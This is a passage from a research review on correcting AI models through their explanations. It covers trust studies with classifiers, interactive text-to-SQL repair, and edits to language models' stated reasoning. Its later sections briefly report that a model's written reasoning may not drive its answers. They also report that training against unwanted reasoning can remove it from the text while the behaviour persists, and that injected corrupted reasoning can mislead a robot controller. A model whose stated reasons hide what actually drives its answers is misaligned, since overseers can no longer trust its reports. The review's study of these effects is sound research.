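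In the first experiment, the classifier was about 76% accurate. Explanations lowered trust in it, while either kind of feedback raised trust. Ratings of frustration followed the same pattern. The table shows the share of people who said using the classifier would frustrate them.

| Feedback to the classifier | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 73% |
| Correct label | 27% | 62% |
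| Useful words | 23% | 48% |

Participants were most frustrated when they saw the classifier's reasons but couldn't give feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues had predicted this because they thought people would want to fix the flaws they saw. But feedback reduced frustration by a similar amount whether or not people saw explanations, and in their comments participants mostly blamed the classifier's poor quality. The explanations seem to have made the poor quality more obvious, so the lower trust may have been warranted.

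The higher trust from feedback is harder to judge, because participants gave their ratings before the classifier had changed. When the researchers later applied the feedback, average accuracy rose to 84% with labels and 86% with words, so participants who expected an improvement were right. But 53% of those who had given no feedback also expected the classifier to get a message right that it had previously got wrong. Some thought it would learn from its mistakes by itself.

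People who supplied words rated the classifier as less accurate than people who gave no feedback, yet they trusted it more. Honeycutt and colleagues' theory about memorable errors would predict the lower accuracy ratings. The people who supplied words may have trusted the classifier more because they expected their words to improve it.

The second experiment used a classifier with 94% accuracy. Neither explanations nor feedback had a consistent effect on trust, but people who had to supply words without seeing an explanation trusted the classifier less than people who saw no explanation and gave no feedback. Feedback could add little to such an accurate classifier, and the words people supplied raised its accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. People may find it odd to be asked for detailed help when the program appears to work and does not show why it needs help.

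### Correcting faces and correcting words

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) followed up their earlier finding with three experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. The first again used faces, but tested the effect of correcting separately from the effect of believing that the program was learning. Some of the 107 participants corrected boxes, while others only judged the photographs. In each group, only some people were told that the program would learn from their responses. Accuracy stayed at 80% throughout.

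Believing that the program was learning made no measurable difference, which counts against disappointment as the cause of the 2020 result. People who corrected boxes thought, more than the others did, that the program had changed for the worse. The researchers conclude that corrections also lowered trust and perceived accuracy in this task, but neither effect was statistically significant in the new analysis, though the effect on perceived accuracy came close. The experiment leaves the original finding on trust weaker, and it is not an independent replication because it reused two of its four groups from 2020.

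The other two experiments come closer to XIL. A naive Bayes classifier decided whether textbook excerpts were about history or computer science and showed the five words that contributed most. The researchers had altered it to treat "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as signs of history, so some of its reasons were visibly wrong. One group gave the classifier no feedback. A second corrected its predictions and rated its words, and a third also replaced the words with a better list. The second and third groups believed the classifier was learning, but it never changed and was 80% accurate in every round.

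Neither kind of feedback significantly affected trust, perceived accuracy or the perceived relevance of the words in an experiment with 144 online workers or in another with 94 students, who saw the rounds in varying orders. In both experiments, all groups came to think, wrongly, that the classifier was becoming more accurate, whereas participants in the face experiment had wrongly thought that the program was getting worse.

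Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to subjectivity. A face is either in a box or not, so correcting the box means fixing an obvious mistake. People can disagree about which five words best identify a history text, so changing the list may feel more like teaching the program how they think. But the researchers acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity within a task. The text experiments also differed in their material and in showing explanations to everyone.

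Another possible explanation is that extra work was more closely tied to errors in the face task than in the text task. People in the face task had extra work only when the program was wrong, while people in the text task could revise the word list even when the prediction was right. An experiment could test this by asking people to adjust boxes around correctly detected faces as well.

### Control, visible improvement and warranted trust

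Feedback can also raise trust. In *When AI moderates online content*, Molina and Sundar (2022) asked 676 people to assess a system that flagged hate speech and posts about suicide. They found that the chance to give feedback raised trust by increasing people's sense of agency. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content*, participants who added their own terms to the AI's list of words trusted the AI as much as a human editor. Adding terms to a list may feel different from repairing one mistake after another.

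The studies are compatible if correcting a model has two opposing effects on trust. It draws attention to errors, which lowers people's opinion of the model's current performance. It also gives them some control and a reason to expect improvement. The first effect would dominate when people spend their time on obvious mistakes, and the second when their corrections can improve a weak model a lot. This explanation fits the results, but no single experiment has tested it.

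It is also unclear whether seeing a model improve can make up for the effect on trust of paying attention to its errors. It did not in the 2020 face experiment, but the improvement there was unrelated to people's corrections. EluciDebug shows users the effect of their feedback by marking the predictions that an edit has changed. Similarly, someone who strikes out "Posting" in an XIL loop could see the word disappear from later explanations. That might be more convincing than a general rise in accuracy. To test this, researchers would have to let people correct a real model and compare their trust with that of people who saw the same improved model without having corrected it. Without that comparison, higher trust could simply reflect a better model.

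Even a clear rise in trust would not show that a correction loop had succeeded. If training removes a confounder from the explanation but the model still uses it, a person whose correction seems to take effect has reason to trust a model that is still faulty. Lower trust can also be the right response, as it may have been for the weak email classifier. A better test would let people decide whether to accept each prediction, and include cases where relying on the confounder gives the wrong answer. Warranted trust would then mean accepting correct predictions and rejecting wrong ones. None of the experiments in which people corrected words or boxes measured this.

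## How do users correct a database query through its explanation?

Studies of database queries come closer to measuring warranted trust, because participants must accept or change a query and researchers can compare the final query with a correct one.

A semantic parser turns a question in ordinary language into a formal query or program. Most of the parsers discussed here write SQL, the standard language for databases made up of tables. According to *SQLens* (2025), AWS, Databricks and Snowflake have adopted parsers based on language models, but the queries still contain errors. A user who can't read SQL has little chance of finding them. The database will run a query that answers the wrong question and return a table that may look reasonable. To notice the mistake, the user needs a plain-language explanation of what the query does.

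### A faithful explanation of the query

*Speak to your Parser* (Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah, 2020) gives an example from a theme park's database. The table adds an explanation in the style of a later system, STEPS.

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Find all the locations whose names contain the word "film" |
| Wrong query | `SELECT Address FROM Locations WHERE Location_Name LIKE '%film%'` |
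| Explanation | 1. Take the locations table. 2. Keep the records whose location name contains "film". 3. Return the address. |
| User's correction | "Address is wrong. I want the name of the locations" |
| Repaired query | `SELECT Location_Name FROM Locations WHERE Location_Name LIKE '%film%'` |

A program can write this explanation by rule. It splits the query into clauses, puts them in the order the database carries them out, and translates each one with fixed phrases, such as "Return" for SELECT. An explanation built this way is guaranteed to be faithful to what the database will do, whereas saliency maps and a language model's free-form account of its reasoning are not guaranteed to be faithful.

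However, the explanation covers only the query. The three steps don't show why the parser chose the address, so correcting them cannot expose a shortcut in the parser. The explanation can still expose a query that returns the right rows from today's data but would fail on other data, which is the nearest equivalent to being right for the wrong reasons.

Rules also can't explain every query. Elgohary and colleagues wrote 57 explanation templates, which covered 85% of the queries in Spider, a collection of about 10,000 questions on 200 databases. Their parser produced 607 wrong queries on Spider's development questions, and the templates did not cover 96 of them.

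Making an explanation more natural can remove the guarantee that it is accurate. In *Towards Transparent Interactive Semantic Parsing via Step-by-Step Correction* (2021), Mo, Lewis and colleagues had people rewrite clumsy template sentences, which shortened them from 17 words to 11 on average. About 3% of the rewritten steps were still inaccurate after checking. A language model that rewrites or composes explanations can make similar errors. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, recommends annotating each clause with the words it came from, for instance by linking a filter on 2023 to the phrase "in 2023". These annotations would help users, but they are claims about why the parser produced each clause, which can't be determined from the query.

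Even when a query is wrong, an accurate explanation of it can also sound like the user's question. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, asked people to find how many authors in a database were named Adam. Four of the ten people who used a language model submitted a query that counted every name containing "Adam", including Douglas Adams and others with that surname, and returned 39 instead of 21. These participants saw only SQL, but many readers would have accepted the faithful explanation "count the authors whose name contains Adam".

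### From yes-or-no questions to editable steps

The main designs date from 2019 to 2023, and their parsers were much weaker than current language models.

*Model-based Interactive Semantic Parsing* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2019) describes MISP, in which a parser builds a query one component at a time and estimates the probability that each component is right. If the probability is below a threshold, such as 0.95, MISP shows the user a yes-or-no question about that component. In the film example, the question might be whether the system needs to return information about the address. If the user answers no, the parser has to choose another column. If the user also rejects three alternatives, MISP keeps its first choice.

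This spares users from finding the mistake themselves, but MISP doesn't ask about mistakes the parser is confident in, a weakness it shares with active learning. Yao and colleagues tested MISP with a simulated user on WikiSQL, a large set of fairly simple questions about Wikipedia tables. With the threshold, it asked 0.8 questions per query and reached 94% accuracy. Asking about every component raised accuracy to 97% but took 6.5 questions per query.

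Three graduate students with little knowledge of SQL then answered MISP's questions about 100 WikiSQL examples. Their answers lowered the parser's accuracy from 89% to 88%, whereas a simulated user raised it to 95%. The students often did not know what the test questions meant. For example, they could not tell that "kanjiža", in a question asking for its city, was an urban settlement. When they could see the table contents and the correct query, accuracy reached 94%. Neither test matches ordinary use, because real users know what they meant to ask but don't have the correct query.

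With a yes-or-no answer, a user can reject the address but can't say what should replace it. Elgohary and colleagues therefore let people write corrections in their own words. Ten annotators read explanations of wrong queries and described what to change, using at most about 15 words. Together with other people's paraphrases, these descriptions form SPLASH, a dataset of 9,314 corrections. In a sample of 200, 81.5% described the repair completely.

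The best program that the researchers trained on SPLASH repaired only 25% of the wrong queries, so interpreting the corrections was harder than writing them. When the researchers shuffled the corrections among the queries, the program repaired 5.6%, which shows that it had used what people wrote. Random masks serve as the same kind of control for image networks.

Corrections usually describe a few small changes, so *NL-EDIT* (Elgohary, Meek and colleagues, 2021) translates a correction into a list of edits instead of writing a new query. For the film question, the edits would remove the address from the SELECT clause and add the location name. A program then applies the edits mechanically, so the rest of the query stays the same.

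NL-EDIT repaired 41% of the wrong queries in SPLASH's test set. A version that never saw the users' corrections still repaired 20%, because it had learned which mistakes the parser tends to make. The users' corrections therefore account for only about half of the repairs. In 17% of cases, the edited query had more errors than before. For example, one user wanted left-handed players in order of birth date and wrote that the players should be left-handed, but NL-EDIT added a condition on the birth date.

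The benefit was also smaller for more accurate parsers. NL-EDIT added 20.3 percentage points to the accuracy of a parser that was right 41% of the time, but only 4.3 points to one that was right 70% of the time. Better parsers leave fewer errors to repair, and the remaining ones tend to be in complex queries with long explanations.

These gains assume that users object only to wrong queries, an assumption that matters more as parsers become more accurate. If a parser is right 90% of the time and a user repairs 40% of its wrong queries, accuracy rises by 4 points, but spoiling about one in 22 of the correct queries would cancel that gain. If the parser is right half the time, the same repair rate adds 20 points, and the user would have to spoil 40% of the correct queries to cancel them.

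Long explanations are easier to correct in pieces. Mo and colleagues present a SPARQL query as a series of simpler questions and let the user replace, delete or insert one. SPARQL is a language for querying databases of linked facts. In their example, the user asks for the official language of the country that contains the Al Sharqia Governorate. The parser correctly looks up the country but then looks up its capital instead of its official language. The user replaces the second question, and the program translates only the new one into SPARQL.

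Fourteen crowdworkers wrote 10,374 dialogues of this kind. The researchers had already worked out the corrections from the correct queries, and the workers only put them into natural English, so the dialogues do not show whether people can find the wrong step.

STEPS, a program presented by Tian, Zhang and colleagues in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023), lets users edit the explanation itself. In the film example, the user changes "address" to "location name" in the third step. The program makes simple substitutions like this directly in the query. For larger changes, a trained model rewrites only the clause that belongs to the edited step.

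The next table shows accuracy before and after correction. The rows are not directly comparable, because MISP's accuracy is the share of queries that return the right result, while accuracy in the other rows is the share that match the correct query.

| System | Questions | Before | After | Source of the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISP | WikiSQL | 85.3% | 93.9% | Simulated user |
| Best program trained on SPLASH | Spider | 41.3% | 53.7% | Annotators who knew no SQL |
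| NL-EDIT | Spider | 41.3% | 61.6% | Annotators who knew no SQL |
| Mo and colleagues | Linked facts | 52.3% | 73.5% | Crowdworkers with prepared corrections |
| STEPS | Spider | 57.6% | 97.9% | Simulated user |

The 97.9% for STEPS is an upper limit because its simulated user finds every wrong step and replaces it with a paraphrased explanation of the correct clause. This effectively tells the system the right query.

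### How often people accept a wrong query

Tian and colleagues also tested STEPS with 24 people, 10 of whom had never used SQL. Each person had ten minutes with each of three tools to answer up to eight questions. With STEPS, they completed 6.7 on average, and 86% of the completed queries were correct, compared with 68% for DIY, which lets users replace parts of a query from menus, and 57% for MISP. People with different levels of SQL knowledge did about equally well, although only four were experts.

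About one in seven queries that people accepted with STEPS was therefore wrong. In some cases, two tables had a column with the same name, and the participant's correction did not specify which table to use. The explanation can look right to someone who hasn't noticed the ambiguity.

The advantage of STEPS probably comes as much from letting users edit the explanation as from the explanation itself. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, Ning, Tian and colleagues (2024) gave 26 people incorrect queries and compared four ways of repairing them. People succeeded 55% of the time when they edited the SQL directly, 56% with a version of DIY that explained each step, 60% with a diagram and 53% with a chatbot. The differences were not statistically significant.

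Most participants said the explained steps helped them find errors, but only about half found the tool useful for fixing them. Its menus let users replace a column but not add or reorganise a clause, which STEPS allows. The chatbot often introduced new mistakes. When one participant asked it to change the column in the SELECT clause, it also changed the column used to join two tables.

*SQLucid* (Tian, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2024), a successor to STEPS, makes each step easier to check. Users can see the intermediate result of every step, and pointing at a column name in the explanation highlights that column in the data. For the Adam question, a list of the matching authors would have shown Abigail and Douglas Adams, which the final count concealed. Ipeirotis and Zheng report that 30 participants completed 85% of their tasks correctly with SQLucid and rated their confidence at 6.4 out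 of 7. Those averages do not show whether people were less confident about the wrong queries.

The annotators who wrote the SPLASH corrections accepted far fewer wrong queries. They saw about 5,000 queries that did not match the correct one and marked 279 as acceptable. Nearly all of the 279 were equivalent to the correct query, and only about 13 were accepted by mistake. But about 87% of the queries the annotators saw were wrong, and they had been told to look for an error, so they had more reason to read every step closely than a person who mostly sees correct queries.

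None of these studies measured how often a fluent explanation leads people to accept a wrong query. That would require showing the same wrong query to some people with an explanation and to others without one. The comparison of STEPS with DIY and MISP suggests that explanations reduce wrong acceptances overall, but STEPS also gave people better ways to repair queries. A fluent explanation could still mislead people about particular mistakes, as in the Adam example.

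### Language models and their users

Ipeirotis and Zheng ran their study with GPT-4o in spring 2025. Twenty people who knew SQL answered 12 questions each, half of them with the language model and half by writing SQL themselves. The language model cut the time per question by 31%, but its users answered 46% correctly, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own queries. This 18-point difference was not statistically significant, and it narrowed to 14 points without one participant for whom the system kept timing out.

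The language-model users submitted 65 wrong answers, 34 of them from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. Users' apparent satisfaction did not reliably indicate a correct answer. Recordings of four of these users were clear enough to analyse, and 10 of the 23 tasks on which they said something positive ended in a wrong answer. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but a plausible wrong answer is still just as hard to notice.

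*How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (Sullivan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 people as they debugged complex queries with and without a language model. The models were already capable of this work, and participants trusted them but varied widely in how much of the work they handed over. Some wanted only a teaching assistant or a sounding board, and withheld information from the model to keep it in that role. These users may prefer an explanation they can work from to a complete repair.

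Large benchmarks still rely on simulated users. *Rethinking Text-to-SQL* (2025) uses one whose requests change during the conversation. GPT-4o succeeded on 58% of these tasks, and on 24% when required to succeed repeatedly. *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025) warns that language models playing the user sometimes reveal parts of the correct query or depart from the task. Its own simulated user first classifies the parser's question, for example as one about a known ambiguity, and then answers from the relevant part of the correct query. This limits leaks, but a simulated user that can see the correct query cannot show whether a person would have noticed an error.

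### One repair or a lasting change

In all the designs from MISP to STEPS, a correction repairs one query and leaves the parser unchanged. If another user asks for all the locations whose names contain "lake", the parser may return addresses again. Elgohary and colleagues state that their aim with SPLASH is to correct the current query, not to retrain the parser. They contrast this with a 2017 system by Iyer and colleagues, in which people judged the parser's results and the parser then trained on the approved queries. Yao and colleagues point out that such training changes the parser's mistakes, which makes it harder to train the component that decides when to ask.

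Recent systems mostly store corrections in a memory without changing the language model's weights. When a user asks a new question, the system retrieves similar cases and adds them to the model's input. *Memo-SQL* (2026) stores the wrong queries and the model's reflections on them as well as the final query, so it can detect a mistake that resembles an earlier one. *MEM-SQL* (2026) stores verified queries at several levels, from whole templates to single blocks, because a new question may need the same tables but a different calculation.

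Cook, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning of Domain Knowledge from Human Feedback in Text-to-SQL*, tested how much a memory of past feedback helps GPT-4o. A simulated expert, which knew the correct query, criticised GPT-4o's attempts at each question until GPT-4o got it right or ran out of attempts. The program then stored the final query and a summary of what the expert had taught. With this memory but no expert, GPT-4o's accuracy on the same questions rose from 33% to 82%.

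Most of that gain came without the expert's explanations, since a memory that held only the questions and their final queries reached 77%. Adding the summaries lowered accuracy to 65% in a version that had to write each query in one go. Because the questions were the same before and after, these figures mainly measure whether the program can find and reuse a stored answer.

Reusing a correction for a different question is harder, because one correction can contain several repairs. *MIRA* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the correction to an earlier query removed duplicates and excluded customers who were inactive or had no orders. A new query needs only the duplicates removed. If the program applies the whole correction, it drops customers who belong in the answer.

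MIRA divides each stored correction into separate repairs by undoing one group of changes at a time and checking against the question and the database whether that group fixed a real error. Before reusing a repair, it checks whether the same error occurs in the new query. Liu and colleagues tested MIRA on 1,785 queries from three parsers. It repaired 261 wrong queries and broke 18 correct ones, a net gain of almost 14 percentage points. This is good evidence that a correction can help with later questions on the same database, but stored corrections do not carry over to other databases.

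MIRA treats each stored correction as the right answer to its question. In practice, users would have to confirm those answers, and with STEPS, about one in seven of the queries users accepted was wrong. Such a mistake affects only one answer if the system repairs a single query, but if the system stores the correction, the mistake can recur whenever somebody asks a similar question. Deleting a bad entry is much easier than retraining a model, but someone first has to find out which entry caused the error.

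## Does correcting a language model's stated reasons change its answers?

Correcting a language model's written reasoning is not guaranteed to change its answer, unlike editing a database query, whose steps the database carries out exactly. Many current models write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps are fed back into the model as it continues, but it may also compute the answer in a way that doesn't depend on them.

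A correction to a model's reasons can go to four places, which differ in how many answers they affect:

| Place | What changes | Answers it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | The steps behind one answer | The current answer |
| Memory | A note that a program retrieves later | Answers to similar questions |
| Instruction | A rule that the system consults for every input | Answers to any input that meets the rule's condition |
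| Weights | The model itself | Potentially all answers |

### Memories that users can correct

The best-known designs for memories and instructions date from 2022. Their results are outdated because the models were far weaker than current ones, but the mechanisms are easy to follow.

*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) had GPT-3, an early large language model, state how it understood each question. Asked for a word similar to "good", GPT-3 replied that the homophone of "good" was "wood". The user, who wanted a synonym, explained that "similar to" means having a similar meaning, and the program stored this explanation with the question. When someone later asked for a word similar to "surprised", the program found the earlier question and added its explanation to the prompt, and GPT-3 answered "amazed". Users can make such a correction without knowing the right answer, as long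 as they know what they meant to ask.

Madaan and colleagues scored GPT-3's stated understanding of each question instead of its answer. With a simulated user, this score rose from 37% to 98% on word-relation questions. The gain is less impressive than it looks, because the score doesn't measure answers and the prompt's examples taught GPT-3 to repeat the stored explanation. They report that a correct understanding almost always led to a correct answer on these simple questions. But on questions about everyday morality, the accuracy of the understanding had a correlation of only 0.36 with the accuracy of the judgement.

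Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark (2022), in *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems*, let users correct individual facts. Their system, TeachMe, works as follows:

1. For each possible answer, a language model writes a few premises from which the answer should follow.
2. The program asks the model whether each premise is true, and rejects the set if the model says no.
3. It scores the remaining sets and gives the answer with the highest score, together with its premises.
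4. If the answer is wrong, the user marks a premise as false or adds a missing fact, and the program stores the correction.
5. For later questions, the program retrieves up to five stored facts that share words with the question, and tries each one as the first premise.

In one example, TeachMe concludes that a magnet can attract a penny. The user adds that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe then gives the same answer with a new premise, that magnets attract copper. The answer changes after the user marks this premise as false. When the user asks about a copper pan, TeachMe retrieves the correction and answers correctly.

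Eight people from the researchers' organisation each corrected TeachMe on five questions, which took about 19 minutes. Its accuracy on 26 related questions rose from 38% to 55%. The researchers had picked questions about five facts that TeachMe struggled with, so the gain is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use. When a simulated user worked through a whole collection of science questions, accuracy rose from 72.6% to 77.0%.

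Stored facts could also mislead the system. One user had taught it that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns. TeachMe retrieved this for a question about which animals breathe with gills, and its answer changed from salmon to penguins. When the eight users' corrections turned a wrong answer into a right one, the reasoning behind the new answer was bad about a fifth of the time. The simulated user would have missed these cases, because it commented only on wrong answers and assumed that right answers had right reasons.

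### Instructions in ordinary language

Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, corrected a classifier of restaurant reviews with written rules. One rule stated that if a review describes food as "bomb", the food is good. The developer writes such rules after looking at some of the classifier's mistakes, and the program combines the most relevant rule with the original prediction:

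*g*(*x*, *c*) · *I*(*x*, *q*) + [1 − *g*(*x*, *c*)] · *f*(*x*)

Here *f*(*x*) is the original prediction for review *x*, and *g* is the estimated probability that the rule's condition *c* holds. *I* is a new prediction that takes the rule's consequence *q* into account. Suppose the classifier gives "The tacos were the bomb" a 10% chance of being positive. If *g* is 0.95 and *I* is 0.98, the result is 94%. For a sentence about police finding a bomb in a restaurant, *g* should be close to zero, so the original prediction barely changes.

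Murty and colleagues trained both parts on artificial examples with invented words, such as "wug", whose meaning changed from one example to the next, so the model could classify them only by reading the rule. On reviews containing slang, the rules raised accuracy from 89.1% to 93.2%. The classifier also got every control sentence right, where the same words had their usual meanings. Simply putting the rule in front of the review lowered accuracy to 85.2% on the slang reviews and 70.1% on the control sentences. Training on 16 labelled reviews matched the rules' accuracy on slang, but with more labels the classifier did worse on the control sentences because it learned to treat "bomb" as praise in every context.

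Estimating whether a rule applies was the weak point. Together, seven rules for recognising married couples in text raised F1 from 65.5 to 72.9, but six of them lowered it when used alone. The chosen rule actually applied in only 72% of the predictions that the rules corrected, so the rest were corrected for the wrong reason.

### Editing the reasoning itself

Since 2025, several interfaces have let people change the reasoning steps a model writes. In *Vis-CoT* (2025), a user can flag a wrong step, delete it and everything that follows from it, or add a new step for the model to continue from.

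In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype called Hippo, which arranges the reasoning of the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 as a tree of topics. Users can add, edit, delete or regenerate any part, and Hippo pauses to prompt them for information only they have, such as their budget. Hippo then puts the edited text back between the markers that enclose the model's reasoning, and the model writes a new answer.

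Sixteen people used Hippo and a version with plain editable text to think about dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who takes advantage of their hospitality. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control at 5.8 with Hippo and 4.2 with plain text, and their awareness of the model's assumptions at 6.3 with Hippo and 4.7 with plain text. Their satisfaction with the answers did not differ significantly. They seldom edited a step unless Hippo displayed a question, and only four typed in their own experiences or opinions with plain text. The dilemmas have no correct answer, so the study can't show whether the edits improved the answers.

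In *Deep Interaction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured whether models answered difficult science and mathematics questions correctly. After a user edits a model's wrong solution, their program compares the two versions and puts the edited passage in bold. It shortens the text before that passage, removes most of the text after it, and hides numbers outside the edit to discourage the model from repeating its old calculation. A second model rewrites the result as a clean outline, which the program sends to the first model with the original question.

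One round of edits raised the share of questions solved from 54% to 75%, compared with 65% when the feedback came as a follow-up message. After four rounds, the share was 87% with edits and 80% with messages. These corrections came from a program that had the reference solutions. The researchers also asked students to correct 200 of the hardest problems. The students' first edits solved only 10, but after four rounds they had solved 172, compared with 150 for the program. The program's total rose by exactly 50 in each round after the first, which suggests that the researchers chose the problems partly by its results. If so, the comparison is weak evidence that the program corrects like a person. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model may follow a mistaken edit and invent a justification for the result.

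Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Co-FactChecker*, give a theoretical reason to prefer editing to conversation. In their system, a fact-checker comments on a model's reasoning about a claim. An editing model turns each comment into a deletion, a changed step or added guidance, and the main model continues from the edited text. In a conversation, the wrong step stays in view. Sahnan and colleagues assume that it keeps influencing the verdict for as long as it does, so that

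*L* ≥ *L*\* + *β*

where *L* is the expected error, *L*\* is the lowest error possible without the wrong step, and *β* is a positive amount that depends on the step's influence. It follows that no message, however informative, can do as well as the best edit. Most of this conclusion is already in the assumption, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

The experiments only weakly support the claim that editing a model's reasoning works better than correcting it through conversation. With a simulated expert that could consult published fact-checks, F1 for the verdicts was 0.28 with editing and 0.24 with conversation on one dataset, and 0.32 and 0.28 on another. Both differences could be due to chance. A version that could add guidance but not delete or change steps reached 0.26 and 0.31, so removing the wrong step, which the proof depends on, contributed little. With larger models,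 editing's advantage over conversation on the second dataset shrank from 8 points to 2.

Two professional fact-checkers and three researchers also tried both methods and generally preferred editing. But one of them found that the editing model had misread a comment and made wrong changes, and that the reasoning was then hard to correct.

People have to find a wrong step before they can edit it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people identified the exact wrong step 85% of the time with an interactive graph, compared with 66% with ordinary reasoning text.

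### Training on corrected reasoning

Developers have to change the model's weights to make a correction last without a stored note. Several methods from 2026 find a wrong step in the model's reasoning, replace it and train on the result. In these methods, language models carry out most of the tasks that a person does in XIL.

In *InT* (2026), a model compares a failed attempt with a reference solution and proposes one new step at or before the first critical error. The step must supply the missing insight without giving away the final answer. *EDIT* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that grade students' answers by a set of rules. It uses signals from inside the model to find steps that seem poorly grounded in the rules or the student's answer. The model then rewrites each one as one to three smaller steps that fix only the local error, and the method filters the results by outcome.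 *MInTRL* (2026) separates finding the error from repairing it. A judge only marks the earliest step that must be replaced, and it must not treat a different valid approach as an error.

These methods give the model more precise feedback than a label on its final answer, but they correct its stated reasons, and the answer may not depend on those. Training against unwanted reasons can remove them from the text without changing the behaviour, just as a penalty can remove a confounder from a saliency map while the network still uses it.

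*LIFT* (2025) trains the model to make its answers depend more on its steps. It replaces one step with a counterfactual statement and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes:

log *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*) − log *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*′)

Here *a* is the answer, *q* is the question, and *r* and *r*′ are the original and altered reasoning. If the probability of the answer falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is about 1.1. If it stays the same, the score is zero, which suggests that the answer did not depend on that step.

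### Do answers follow the written steps?

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tested whether a model's answers depend on its stated reasoning steps. They used chains of invented facts, so they could work out how each edit to a step should affect the answer. In a simplified example, a prompt states that Ana's boss is Ben, that Ben's house is red and that Carla's house is blue. Asked for the colour of Ana's boss's house, the model writes "Ben" as its first step and then answers "red". If someone changes that step to "Carla" and lets the model continue, the answer should become "blue".

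Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, gave the predicted answer after 88.2% of such edits. However, the altered text is part of the model's input, so the model may just be following it. A second test left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activity at that step with activity from a run in which the step was different. The answer changed as predicted in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the replacement was made at a random position. Replacing the activity at the underlying fact in the prompt changed the answer as predicted in 83% of cases, so the written steps accounted for most of the effect that this method could detect.

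An even smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 67.6% on the first test and 54.8% on the second. Its score on the second test fell from 68% for chains of two facts to 30% for chains of six, so its written steps mattered less as the problems became harder.

The first test is more relevant to someone who wants to change an answer by editing the text. The second is better evidence that the original answer came from the displayed step. The edits in the first test also contradicted the prompt, which in the example still says that Ana's boss is Ben, so a model that follows 88% of such edits will probably follow many mistaken corrections too.

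Other experiments have found large effects in less artificial tasks. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting hints into the reasoning of three models to stop them mentioning something that appeared in over 99% of their normal responses. With the hints, two Qwen models mentioned it less than 15% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 26% or 44% of the time, depending on the hint. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports a test of a robot controller that writes out its reasoning before it acts. After a corrupted instruction had lowered the controller's success rate, inserting correct reasoning raised it by 47.8 percentage points. Inserting corrupted reasoning after a correct instruction lowered the rate by 20.8 points, so access to the robot's reasoning can be used to mislead it as well as correct it.

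How much a reasoning step influences the answer depends on the model and on where the step falls in the chain. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an evaluation of 12 open-weight models in which faithfulness ranged from about 40% to 90% and depended more on a model's training than on its size. It also cites a finding that steps stop influencing the answer after about 70–85% of the chain, so correcting a step near the end may not change the answer.

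An unchanged answer can mean that the model ignored an inserted error or that it corrected the error. *RFEval* (2026) therefore also checks whether the whole text is consistent. A model that accepts the altered reasoning but still gives its old answer counts as unfaithful.

All of these tests need visible steps, but recent models increasingly solve hard problems without writing any. *VERS* (2026) presents a way to edit a description of the model's internal state instead. One component puts the state into words, and another turns the original and edited descriptions back into numbers. The difference between the two is then added to the model's state. Like switching off internal features, this does not rely on the model's own account of its reasons. At the points tested, the model expressed doubt in 9% of its next paragraphs. An edit that added doubt raised this to 35%, while a random change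 of the same size did not. The test covered only the next paragraph, so it does not show that such edits correct final answers.

### Do models use feedback that is right?

A model that is easy to steer by editing its text may still fail to use a correct explanation of its mistake. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models near-ideal feedback. After each wrong answer, a second model with access to the correct answer explained the mistake without revealing that answer. The first model then tried again, up to ten times.

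Accuracy rose quickly over the first few attempts, then levelled off below what the models would have reached by using all the valid feedback. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, even the best models fell 15–25 percentage points short, or about five to seven problems. On difficult science questions, the gap was 3–8 points. In multiple-choice tests, models often returned to the same one or two wrong options instead of trying the others. Jiang and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors occurred because models failed to use the feedback, not because the feedback was bad.

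The strongest model in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is well behind current models, so the gaps may now be smaller. The explanations also clearly helped. Llama 4 Maverick scored 73% on AIME with them, 27 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

Models can also improve an answer without any feedback, which makes corrections look more effective than they are. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions made with and without the user's comment. On naturalistic data, a large model resolved 89% of the problems when given the comment and 70% without it. A small model resolved 53% with the comment and 26% without it. The comments helped both models, but the large model could have made most of its repairs without them, much as NL-EDIT could repair some database queries without seeing the user's correction.

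Openness to feedback can do harm when the feedback is wrong. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) studies how models revise their answers under the influence of others, and reports that they are more easily misled than corrected.

### When is an edit only a new prompt?

In Deep Interaction, the edited solution becomes part of a new prompt, and the model starts again. *Co-CoT* (2025) works entirely through conversation. The user asks the model to revise or drop a step, and the model rewrites the chain of reasoning. Hippo and Co-FactChecker put the edit into the reasoning itself, but the model still only uses the edit as text to continue from.

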